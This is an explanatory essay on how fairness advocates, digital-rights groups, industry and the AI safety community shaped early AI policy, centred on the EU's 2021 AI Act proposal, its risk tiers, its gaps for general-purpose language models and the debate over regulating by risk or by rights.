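# Fairness advocates, AI safety advocates and the making of early AI law

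## Who argued about AI policy before 2021, and what did each group want?

Artificial intelligence policy is the laws, standards, public spending and official guidance that governments use to steer how people build and use AI. It became a field of its own in the second half of the 2010s, when companies and public agencies began to use machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) to screen job applicants, score criminal defendants and recognise faces. Governments wrote their first AI policies between about 2016 and 2021, focusing mainly on discrimination, privacy and product safety. The most ambitious was the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in 2024. Some researchers were already warning of catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control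 over AI, but their warnings had almost no effect on the early texts.

### The groups

Fairness advocates, or AI ethics advocates, were researchers, campaigners and officials concerned with harm from AI already in use, such as discrimination, opaque decisions and surveillance. The AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, was among the most prominent. In *Let's begin with better regulation, protecting workers, and applying "truth in advertising" rules to AI* (2018), it asked governments to give existing regulators in fields such as health and education more power to audit AI. It opposed a single national AI safety body, which it thought would lack the expertise each field needs. It also wanted strict national laws on facial recognition, and Digital Watch reported that a year later the institute asked regulators to ban the technology in important decisions. The Algorithmic Justice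 League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded in 2016, also campaigned on facial recognition. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she asked the US Congress to stop police from adopting it until regulation was in place.

Digital-rights groups shared most of these concerns but argued from fundamental-rights law, and they distrusted voluntary "ethics" principles as a substitute for binding rules. The main ones in Brussels were European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaigning organisations, and Access Now, an international group. Their demands are on record because the Commission ran a public consultation on AI in 2020, and *What rights matter* (Niklas and Dencik, 2021) analysed submissions from 74 organisations. EDRi asked for mandatory human rights impact assessments. Access Now wanted public bodies to disclose the AI systems they use, and outright bans on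 uses incompatible with fundamental rights.

The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and organisations whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Its centres before 2021 included the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. These organisations had close ties. For example, all three of CSER's founders spoke at a conference that the Future of Life Institute held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017 (CSER, 2017).

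The AI safety community's requests to governments were often less alarming than the reasons behind them. Kemp, Cihon and colleagues, researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, wrote *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* for a panel that the UN Secretary-General had set up in July 2018. They warned that "high-level machine intelligence" could cause catastrophic damage through accident or misuse if it did not share society's values. The term meant an unaided system that performs as well as an average human on most cognitive tests and economically relevant tasks. The researchers proposed a UN regime for AI, an intergovernmental panel to measure and forecast progress, and possibly a UN research organisation. They listed algorithmic bias and privacy among the near-term problems that the same regime should address.

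Arguments about catastrophe were even less prominent in Washington. The Future of Life Institute employed an adviser on government affairs, Jared Brown, and described his job as reducing global catastrophic and existential risk by influencing US policy. Yet its letter *Support for H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), which names Brown as the contact, never mentions catastrophe. The letter endorses federal money for safety research, ethics statements from grant applicants and a voluntary risk framework from the national standards institute, NIST. Fairness advocates could have supported most of these measures.

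Industry was the largest organised group. Of the 1,215 contributions to the Commission's consultation, companies sent 222 and business associations 130, compared with 138 from non-governmental organisations and 22 from trade unions. Business submissions mentioned human rights less than the others did and tended to treat rights as a matter of technical procedure. Google, for example, described how it checks training data for bias. The American Chamber of Commerce asked for large investments in education and retraining. Not all companies resisted regulation. In December 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly listed bias, invasion of privacy and mass surveillance as risks of facial recognition, and Buolamwini quoted that list to Congress.

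Officials wanted both to promote AI and to make it trustworthy. The European Commission called these aims an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust". Between 2018 and 2020 it took advice from a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people, who quarrelled over which dangers to name. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency pressed the Commission to start from rights law. In the United States, White House officials drafted guidance on AI regulation in January 2020. They warned that a system's pursuit of its goals may diverge from what people intended. Safety researchers had a similar worry, but the officials tied the problem to consequences such as lost privacy and weakened civil rights.

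These groups overlapped. Timnit Gebru was working at Microsoft Research when she co-published the best-known study of bias in face analysis. Charlotte Stix coordinated the Commission's expert group while writing with Matthijs Maas of CSER about how to reconcile the camps. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) objected to the usual division into "near-term" and "long-term" camps because it combined four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. For instance, a researcher might study the effects of today's systems on inequality over many decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone still found differences in priorities. They judged that AI Now's research focused on the immediate effects of current systems, while research at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI focused mostly on long-range effects.

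### Two cases of present harm

COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend, was the first case to give fairness advocates statistical evidence. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, brought it to wide notice in May 2016 with *Machine Bias*. In 2014 the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, had asked the federal sentencing commission to study whether such scores were biased. The commission did not launch a study, so ProPublica did its own.

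ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records. Reporters obtained the scores through a public records request, counted any score above 4 as a prediction of higher risk, and checked who went back to jail on a new charge within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

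Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected ProPublica's analysis. So did three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Both sides could find support in ProPublica's own figures. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so the score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. But 51% of all black defendants in the sample reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants, and this difference affects the error rates. A group's false-positive rate equals its odds of reoffending, times the odds that a higher-risk score is wrong, times the share of reoffenders whom the score catches. For black defendants that gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%. For white defendants it gives 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%. When reoffending rates differ between groups,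 an imperfect score cannot be equally reliable for both and also make both kinds of error at equal rates. More data will not settle which kind of equality the law should demand, because that is a question of values.

Meanwhile, judges were using COMPAS scores to sentence people. In Wisconsin, Paul Zilly had pleaded guilty to stealing a lawnmower and some tools, under a deal for a year in county jail. The judge looked at his scores, threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, the judge cut the term to 18 months, which the judge thought would have been the likely sentence without COMPAS.

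In the second case, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, choosing the countries to balance skin type and sex. A dermatologist settled the skin-type labels. Buolamwini and Gebru calculated error rates for four subgroups as well as overall.

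| Program | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's overall error rate of 12.1% hid the fact that its program failed on about one darker-skinned woman in three. The photographs were posed portraits, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected worse results on ordinary pictures. Their study has a limit that matters for policy, because it measured guesses about sex, whereas police use face recognition to identify people. When Buolamwini presented the results to the House oversight committee on 22 May 2019, she added evidence about identification, including the case of a Brown University student whom a system had wrongly matched to a suspect in the Sri Lanka bombings.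 Quartz reported that members of both parties criticised police use of the technology at that hearing. Five weeks later Buolamwini submitted testimony to a second House committee.

Safety advocates had no comparable evidence. The system that Kemp and colleagues feared did not exist, so nobody could audit it, count its errors or find a person it had harmed. Critics emphasized this. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the case for early work rests on how bad the outcome could be and how long preparation takes, not on the danger being close. Safety researchers could also point to failures in existing systems as small-scale previews, though it was disputed whether one could extrapolate from them. But neither argument gave legislators a constituent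 with a grievance. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, observed that highly public incidents of discrimination, opacity or surveillance had driven shifts in AI policy, citing the British government's visa-sorting algorithm as one example. They offered a few illustrations and no systematic test, but the pattern fits both cases.

### Agenda-setting, policy windows and path dependence

In political science, agenda-setting is the stage of policy-making when officials and politicians decide which problems to take up and which remedies to consider. Much of a law's content depends on this stage, because a problem nobody has raised does not come to a vote. For example, the Commission's 2020 questionnaire offered "The use of AI may lead to discriminatory outcomes" as a ready-made answer. Niklas and Dencik searched the responses and found "discrimination" 196 times and "privacy" 226 times,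 but "labour rights" or "workers rights" only twice. They searched only for terms about rights and social policy, so their counts don't show how often anyone raised catastrophe.

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of when policy changes in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three mostly separate streams: problems that catch officials' attention, proposals that specialists have already worked out, and the political mood. A policy window opens when the three meet, often after a shock or a change of leadership, and it soon closes. People with a proposal ready at that moment have a large advantage over those who still need to write one. For European AI law, the obvious candidate for such a moment is 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation within her first 100 days as Commission president, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Regulate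 fast, figure out the details later* (2025) recounts.

Path dependence is the idea that early choices make later ones harder to change. Once a law has sorted AI into categories, regulators hire staff to enforce them, companies build compliance departments around them and standards bodies write specifications to fit. Adding to the scheme is then easier than replacing it. Stix and Maas applied both ideas to AI before the EU had proposed anything. They warned of a "closing window of opportunity", after which public perceptions and the interests of those involved would settle around whichever framing came first. This forecast could prove wrong, because legislators amend laws and a new shock can open a second window.

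### How the EU makes a law

Only the European Commission can propose EU legislation, and it often publishes a white paper first to test its ideas. Its proposal then goes to two bodies with equal power to amend it: the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, in which ministers represent the national governments (Arda, 2024, *Taxonomy to Regulation*). Each works out its own position. Their negotiators then meet with the Commission in informal talks called trilogues to find a text both can accept, and both must formally approve the result. The treaties allow up to three readings, with a conciliation committee if the second fails. An idea can therefore enter a law at several points after the proposal, but its backers then need a sponsor in the Parliament or among the governments.

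### Main events, 2016–2026

- May 2016: ProPublica publishes its investigation of COMPAS.
- January 2017: The Future of Life Institute holds its Asilomar conference on beneficial AI.
- February 2018: Buolamwini and Gebru publish *Gender Shades*.
- June 2018: The Commission appoints its High-Level Expert Group on AI.
- February 2020: The Commission publishes its White Paper on AI and opens the consultation.
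- April 2021: The Commission proposes the AI Act.
- November 2022: The American company OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT.
- December 2023: Parliament and Council reach political agreement on the AI Act.
- August 2024: The AI Act enters into force.
- July 2025: The Commission publishes the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that shows providers of general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models) how to meet their duties under the Act.
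- 2026: The EU adopts the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act and postpones its rules for high-risk systems.

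## What did the EU's 2021 proposal regulate, and what did it leave out?

The European Commission's draft AI Act, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), COM(2021) 206, has 85 articles and nine annexes. The Commission adapted much of it from EU product safety law, which governs goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that law, a manufacturer must establish that a product meets certain requirements before selling it, and can then sell it in every member state. The Commission extended this scheme to software and used it to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

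The proposal defined AI broadly, as software that uses one of a list of techniques to generate content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The list included logical and statistical methods as well as machine learning. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) thought that the definition captured some features of most software. The proposal's duties were much narrower. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* described options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI. The Commission chose to put requirements on high-risk systems and invite everyone else to adopt voluntary codes of conduct, which it expected to keep compliance costs to a minimum. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), a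 web page announcing the draft, listed four levels of risk for "specific uses of AI": unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

### Banned practices

Article 5 contained four bans:

- selling or using AI that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal techniques, in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm
- selling or using AI that exploits a group's age or disability, with the same likely result
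- social scoring for public authorities, where a score for a person's trustworthiness leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life
- live remote biometric identification by police in public places, such as facial recognition on a network of street cameras.

Despite the ban, national governments could allow police to use live identification to find victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use, though in emergencies approval could come afterwards. The Commission gave its reasons for the bans in the recitals, the explanatory clauses that open an EU law, which EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* reproduces. The Commission argued that live identification could make people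 feel constantly watched and deter them from public assembly, and that social scoring could exclude whole groups. Digital-rights groups commonly raised the same concerns.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that the bans on manipulation would have much effect. They thought Commission officials' examples bordered on the fantastical: an inaudible sound that keeps truck drivers at the wheel too long, and a talking doll that encourages children to do dangerous things. The bans applied only if harm to an individual was likely, although manipulation often does its damage gradually. They also required intent, which few sellers would admit to. The ban on police facial recognition was clearer but covered only live systems, so officers could still run it on footage of a protest afterwards, under the rules for high-risk systems. European companies could also keep selling live systems abroad.

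### High-risk systems

An AI system could count as high-risk in two ways. The first was through existing safety law. It covered any AI system that was a product, or a safety component of a product, under an EU law listed in Annex II, if that law already required an outside body to check the product. AI in some machinery and medical devices would qualify. Cars and aircraft fell outside this route, and the Commission planned to add the same requirements to their own rules later.

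The other way was through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

1. biometric identification and categorisation of people
2. management and operation of critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment, management of workers and access to self-employment
5. access to essential services and benefits
6. law enforcement, including tools that predict reoffending or evaluate evidence
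7. migration, asylum and border control, including tools that help officials examine visa applications
8. administration of justice and democratic processes, including tools that help judges interpret facts and law.

Several entries on the proposal's high-risk list resemble cases that fairness advocates had publicised. The list would cover police software that predicts reoffending from a personal profile, and a visa-sorting algorithm like the British government's. The resemblance alone does not show that advocates got these entries included.

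Under Article 7, the Commission could add uses within the eight areas unless Parliament or the Council objected, but it could not add new areas. When deciding, it had to consider whether a use had already caused harm or serious concern, as documented in reports to national authorities. Investigations like ProPublica's would help make that case. The Commission also had to consider how severe the harm could become and how many people it could affect, so a large harm that had not yet happened could also count if the use fell within one of the eight areas.

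A system's risk class depended on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider had in mind, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A program that sorts documents, for example, would not be high-risk if sold to archivists, but would be if sold to employers for sorting job applications. Product safety law had long worked this way. The approach spared harmless software from regulation, but it also gave providers considerable control over how their systems were classified. The Commission addressed part of this problem by requiring providers of high-risk systems to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and by treating anyone who changed the purpose of a high-risk system as its provider. Neither rule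 applied to a system that was not high-risk to begin with, however foreseeable its misuse was.

### A CV-screening tool

A company might sell software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, with a brochure saying that employers can use it to decide whom to interview. That purpose falls under employment, so the software would be high-risk and Articles 9 to 15 would apply.

| Article | General duty | What the seller of the CV tool would do |
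|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify, test for and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Consider, for example, that the tool may rank women lower, or that busy recruiters may reject everyone near the bottom unread |
| 10: data governance | Use suitable data and examine them for bias | Check the past applications and hiring decisions from which the tool learned |
| 11: technical documentation | Show authorities how the system meets the requirements | Describe the design, the data, the tests and the accuracy for particular groups |
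| 12: record-keeping | Build in automatic logs | Make it possible to trace how the tool ranked a batch of applicants |
| 13: transparency to users | Supply clear instructions, including known limits | Tell employers how accurate the tool is, and how it performs for the groups it will rank |
| 14: human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Let recruiters ignore a ranking, and warn them about relying on it too readily |
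| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve appropriate accuracy and resist errors and attacks | Guard against CVs that applicants have written to trick the model |

Article 10 came closest to the fairness advocates' concerns. It required the seller to examine its data "in view of possible biases", look for gaps and work out how to fill them. The data had to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, with suitable statistical properties for the groups the system would affect. They also had to suit the place and setting of use. For example, records from Finnish engineering firms might be a poor basis for ranking Portuguese nurses. If those firms had hired mostly men, the seller would also need to check whether the tool had learned to prefer men. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that a recital softened these demands, since data had to meet them only "sufficiently"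 and in view of the intended purpose.

To find discrimination, a seller often needs to know the ethnicity or other sensitive characteristics of the people in its data. EU data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the use of such information and has no specific exemption for detecting bias. Article 10 of the proposal created one for providers of high-risk systems, where the use was strictly necessary and came with safeguards such as encryption. The exemption did not cover other systems, so a company checking a lower-risk product for ethnic bias would have had more legal difficulty than the seller of the CV tool.

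The proposed fines suggest that the Commission gave data quality more weight than the seller's other duties. The maximum fine for breaching Article 10 was €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, the same as for a banned practice. For those other duties it was €20 million or 4%. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximums would be €60 million and €40 million.

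The draft did not specify which kind of fairness sellers had to achieve. As the COMPAS dispute showed, measures of fairness can conflict. Article 10 required an examination for bias, and Article 9 required tests against metrics chosen in advance, but neither named a metric or an acceptable gap between groups. Two sellers could choose conflicting measures and both claim to comply.

That choice would probably pass to CEN and CENELEC, the private European standards organisations. The Commission could ask them to write technical standards, and the law would presume that a seller who followed them had met its requirements. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the real rule-making would take place in this standard-setting. They worried that consumer groups lacked the money and experience to take part, and that the European Parliament had no binding veto over the standards.

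Under Article 43 of the proposal, providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, other than biometric ones, would assess their own compliance, with no outside auditor. The seller of a CV-screening tool, for example, would sign a declaration, attach the CE mark also used on toys, register the tool in a public EU database and monitor it after sale. Biometric systems would need an outside check only if the provider had not fully applied standards or equivalent Commission specifications. The Commission hoped to have standards ready before the law applied, so Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the auditors created for the Act might never have any work.

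The employer had lighter duties. It had to follow the instructions, monitor the tool, keep the logs under its control and suspend use if a serious risk appeared. Its duty to supervise the tool depended on what the seller wrote in the instructions. A leaked earlier draft had required employers and other users to let human overseers disregard the system without fear of negative consequences, but the published text left such matters to the user's discretion. The duties did little directly for a rejected applicant. Information went from the seller to the employer and the authorities, and neither Article 13 nor Article 29, which sets out the employer's duties, entitled the applicant to an explanation. These duties were to apply two years after the law entered into force, though the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules.

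### Transparency duties and everything else

Article 52 required three disclosures, whether or not a system was high-risk. Providers of systems meant to interact with people, such as chatbots, had to design them so that people knew they were dealing with a machine, unless this was obvious. Organisations that used emotion recognition or biometric categorisation had to inform the people exposed to it, and those that published deepfakes had to label them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that disclosure was a weak answer to emotion recognition, because there was little scientific support for reading feelings from faces.

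The proposal set no mandatory requirements for systems outside these classes. Pingen (2021) gave spam filters as the typical example. Member states and the Commission would encourage providers of such systems to follow the high-risk requirements voluntarily.

### A text model with no stated purpose

Suppose another company trains a large language model, which can write, summarise, translate or sort text on request. It sells access to software developers, who decide what to use the model for. In 2021, OpenAI was selling access to such a model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

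The model is an AI system under the draft because it generates content. The bans on manipulation do not cover it unless the company intends it to distort behaviour. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that sellers of manipulative tools could avoid those bans by offering a general system and letting the buyer configure it. The model is not high-risk either, because it is not a safety component of a product such as a lift, and Annex III lists uses, of which the company has declared none. Articles 9 to 15 therefore do not apply, so the company need not examine its training data for bias, document the model or assess its risks.

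Even the chatbot disclosure rule was unclear. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked who the provider would be if someone used GPT-3 to write Twitter posts, and whether OpenAI would have to make the model end every text with "#bot". That would make little sense for a system that can just as easily write fake legislation. They suggested dropping the sharp distinction between provider and user, because a customer who configures a model is partly both.

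If a third company builds a CV tool on top of the model and markets it for recruitment, that company becomes the provider and takes on every duty in the table. It must document its use of other companies' pre-trained systems, but it probably cannot examine the text the model learned from, and Article 10 does not require the model's maker to help. An employer might instead paste CVs straight into the model. In that case, nobody has sold a recruitment system, and it is unclear whether the employer has become the provider of one or is just using a system that is not high-risk. The applicant may suffer the same discrimination in each case. Parliament and Council added rules for general-purpose models during the later negotiations.

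### What the Commission left out, and its reason

The Commission's draft put no duties on models as such and set no threshold for compute, the computing power used to train a model. Compute appeared only in Annex IV, as one item in the technical documentation for high-risk systems. A company that trained a very capable model had no duties under the draft if it did not sell the model, put it into service or supply its output for use in the EU. The draft also excluded AI that only armed forces develop or use.

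The Commission's proposal also did not address the possibility that people might permanently lose control of an AI system. A few provisions came close, but they treated each system as a separate product that might fail. Article 14 required that a human overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system, for instance with a "stop" button, but the safety community feared systems that their operators could no longer stop. The definition of a serious incident included deaths and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

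In the memorandum, the European Commission said it wanted to intervene only where a particular use already gave good reason to worry, or where officials could expect such worries "in the near future". It similarly described Annex III as covering a limited number of systems whose risks had already materialised or probably soon would. The standard makes sense for a law about trade in products, because each duty costs money and officials must justify it. It also disadvantages anyone worried about catastrophe, because it depends on how soon and how concretely a risk will appear rather than on how bad the outcome could be.

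The same reason is less convincing for general-purpose models. GPT-3 was already on sale, and officials could foresee that a buyer might use it for hiring without forecasting superhuman machines. The broadest option they had considered, mandatory requirements for all AI regardless of risk, would have covered it. The Commission called the framework "future-proof" because officials could update the list of techniques and the entries in Annex III, but they could not use these powers to regulate a model without a declared use. Legislators would have had to amend the law to do that.

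### How legal scholars judged the draft

Hildebrandt (2021), in *The proposal for an EU AI Act of 21 April 2021*, described her first impression as "one of awe", because the Commission had tied together concerns about health, safety and fundamental rights without reinventing existing law. Researchers at the University of Aberdeen saw a tension between regulating a market and protecting rights. This tension was visible in the treaty articles behind the proposal. The Commission relied on the EU's powers over data protection only for the restrictions on police facial recognition, and on its power to harmonise the internal market for the rest.

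Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius approved of having different rules for different levels of risk. Their most serious objections concerned enforcement and whether national governments could set stricter rules. The draft put duties mainly on high-risk systems, but its stated scope was all AI. They concluded that a member state would therefore need a special exception, approved by the Commission, to restrict the sale of any AI system, even one on which the EU imposed no duties. It was unclear whether states could still restrict the use of such systems. They called the result a "cliff edge" from some rules to practically none, and were thinking of gaps in the protection of fundamental rights. The same limit would have applied to a government that wanted its own safety rules for the sale of general text models.

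## Did fairness advocates design the risk-based approach?

Commission officials based the 2021 proposal largely on existing ideas. They took the central one, sorting AI by risk, from product regulation and expert advisers, not from fairness advocates. The main digital-rights groups in Brussels campaigned against this approach. Fairness advocates deserve more credit for some of the rules within the risk tiers, especially the bans.

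### Product safety law and the expert group

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) traces the EU's "New Approach" to product safety to a 1985 Council resolution. By 2022 the framework consisted of 29 directives, most of them product-specific. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) traces the EU's whole package of AI laws, including its plans for liability and cybersecurity, to older product safety rules.

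The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) openly proposed checking AI through the systems that already existed for other products. It also listed gaps in product law, which generally covered goods but not services and focused on the moment of sale, although a machine-learning system may change afterwards. It was unclear whether the law covered stand-alone software, such as a CV-screening tool.

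Product law gave officials little help in deciding which uses of AI endanger people's rights enough to need regulation, because no one can put a figure on a threat to equality or dignity the way an engineer can estimate how often a lift's brakes will fail. Two advisory bodies took up that question in 2019.

The first was the Commission's own High-Level Expert Group, which published policy recommendations in June. ALLAI, whose founders had contributed to the recommendations, summarised them in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The summary lists a risk-based approach to new AI rules, with extra precaution for "specifically risky AI". Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* also reported that the group favoured risk-based governance. The experts also wanted a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals.

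Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now's European policy manager, was one of the experts on the body that recommended grading AI by risk. Access Now's response, *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, welcomed the ban on mass scoring and the call for stronger limits on biometrics, but did not mention the risk-based approach. Hidvegi herself said that Europe needed safeguards and red lines more than wider use of AI.

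### The German pyramid

The German government set up the Data Ethics Commission in July 2018 and gave it a year to propose rules for data and algorithms. Its *Opinion* of October 2019 contains 75 recommendations. The members proposed rules for "algorithmic systems" in general, rather than only for AI, because they thought other software raised many of the same ethical and legal questions.

They proposed ranking each application by its "criticality", or potential for harm, based on how likely and how severe the harm would be. Likelihood depends partly on how large a role the algorithm plays in a decision and whether its effects are reversible. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the harm to society as a whole, which could far exceed the sum of individual harms. It could also matter whether the state or a company with great market power ran the system.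 The members then matched five levels of criticality to increasingly strict rules.

| Level of harm in the German pyramid | German measures | Nearest class in the 2021 proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: none or negligible | No special measures | Minimal risk | Almost none |
| 2: some | Measures such as a published risk assessment, transparency duties and later inspections | Limited risk | The proposal requires only disclosure, in a few cases |
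| 3: regular or significant | The above, plus approval before use, for example by licence | High risk | Most providers of listed uses check themselves |
| 4: serious | The above, plus tools such as a live interface for constant official oversight | High risk | The proposal has no separate class and no live oversight |
| 5: untenable | Complete or partial ban | Unacceptable risk | The proposal bans four practices, with exceptions for police |

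The two schemes agree most closely at the highest and lowest risk levels. In the middle, the Commission asked for much less. For example, if regulators put a dating app's matching software at level 2, its operator would have to publish a risk assessment covering discrimination and error rates for particular groups. Under the Commission's proposal, the operator would have no duties.

The resemblance also comes partly from how the risk levels were presented. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Pyramid of risks* (2021) shows four levels, as the Commission's web page did, but Allen & Overy's *A proposal for the Regulation of AI offers the first structured approach* (2021) counted three. The "limited risk" level is doubtful because its disclosure duties also apply to high-risk systems, which makes it more like an extra rule than a separate tier.

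In *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, Christiane Wendehorst, who co-chaired the German body, found many of that body's points in the draft, including the risk-based approach, and her first reaction was largely positive. She warned, however, that a similar pyramid in similar colours "should not distract" from very important differences. The German body had wanted people to receive explanations of decisions about them, and had wanted consumer associations to be able to sue. The Commission gave affected people no explanation and no individual right to enforce the rules. Wendehorst had every reason to claim that the proposal came from her body's work, so her emphasis on the differences is credible.

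### The White Paper of February 2020

Officials certainly knew the German scheme. The European Commission cited it in the White Paper, along with a Danish "Data Ethics Seal" and a Maltese certification programme, as a sign that member states were taking separate approaches. It warned that the single market could fragment without a common approach. The Commission divided AI into high-risk applications and everything else, rather than adopting the German scheme's five levels, and offered the second group a voluntary quality label.

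An application would generally count as high-risk only if it met two criteria. It had to belong to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and it had to be used in a way that created significant risks. The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment system, where a fault would not normally justify regulation even though healthcare might be a listed sector.

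The Commission then made exceptions. Recruitment software, and other AI affecting workers' rights, would always be high-risk because employment matters so much to people and EU law already protects equality at work. So would remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. In the 2021 proposal, officials turned the exceptions into the general method by listing particular uses instead of requiring an application to pass both tests.

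Governments had asked for something like the risk-based approach. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), the European Council, made up of national leaders, called in 2020 for a clear determination of which AI applications were high-risk. The Parliament passed a resolution in October 2020 with its own draft regulation on AI ethics attached.

Both of the White Paper's tests depended on where and how AI was used. A text model with no declared purpose would have met neither, so the gap in the 2021 proposal was already present in the Commission's thinking a year earlier.

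### Rights or risks?

Access Now's *Submission to the Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (June 2020) accused the Commission of reversing its priorities, arguing that officials wanted more AI and were making it trustworthy in order to get it. Access Now developed its objection to the risk-based design in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published in February 2021, two months before the Commission's proposal.

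Access Now accepted that risk assessment helps companies manage their own operations, but the EU's approach would have them weigh their operational risks against other people's fundamental rights. A person holds a right whether or not a violation is likely, so Access Now thought the two should not be weighed against each other. Companies also gain from playing down the risks of products they want to sell.

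Supporters of the approach often cited the GDPR as a precedent. Access Now replied that the GDPR gives people rights over their data and obliges companies to protect those rights, and that it refers to risk only in specific situations, such as a data breach. It quoted the EU's data protection authorities, who had insisted during the GDPR negotiations that people keep their rights whatever the level of risk. In its earlier submission, Access Now had criticised the one part of the GDPR that resembled the Commission's plan, because that part lets organisations decide for themselves whether their data processing is high-risk and therefore needs an impact assessment.

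Another part of the argument was that harms are hard to predict. Software that guesses people's gender from their faces is widespread, and many consider it trivial, but it systematically misclassifies trans and gender non-conforming people. If officials sort systems in advance, they will put some harmful ones in the low-risk class, where nobody will check them. For other systems, Access Now rejected the word "risk" altogether. It argued that mass facial recognition in public places would violate rights even if it worked perfectly, so no safeguard could make it acceptable.

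Access Now therefore wanted bans on such uses and a human rights impact assessment for all AI. The developer or user would have to show that a system did not violate rights, and affected people could contest the result. Risk grading would serve only as a "secondary mechanism" for choosing safeguards after the assessment.

The European Commission defended its approach as proportionate. It wanted effective rules that didn't overburden companies, especially small ones, and criteria clear enough for a company to tell whether the rules applied to it. Existing law, including the GDPR and the directives against racial and sex discrimination, would still apply to systems outside the high-risk class. Legislators kept this reasoning in the final Act. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) quotes a recital that calls for rules matched to the intensity and scope of the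 risks.

Access Now overstated its case against weighing rights. EU law lets governments limit most rights where this is necessary and proportionate, and Access Now itself recommended those two standards for assessments by public bodies. Its objection to who does the weighing was stronger, and the 2021 proposal partly addressed it. Legislators decided which uses were high-risk, so a company could not declare its hiring tool safe, but the company still defined the tool's purpose and usually checked its own compliance.

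Commission officials justified a new law partly by arguing that opacity prevents people and authorities from finding out whether an AI decision broke existing rules, but this is equally true of systems outside the high-risk class. Someone harmed by one of those systems keeps their legal rights but does not get the records that might prove a violation. Assessing every system would have reduced that problem, though it would have required paperwork for harmless software. It would probably also have covered general-purpose text models, because it did not depend on a list of uses.

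Economic aims help to explain why officials kept the design anyway. According to its first recital, which EU Monitor reproduces, the law aims to improve the internal market, partly by stopping member states from imposing their own restrictions. Paul (2024), in *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"*, calls the approach only "nominally" risk-based. Two standard explanations of such regulation are that officials are solving problems rationally or seeking legitimacy. Paul argues that neither fully explains the Commission's choice, and connects it with the making of a competitive common AI market. The White Paper treated the German pyramid as a symptom of fragmentation, which fits that interpretation.

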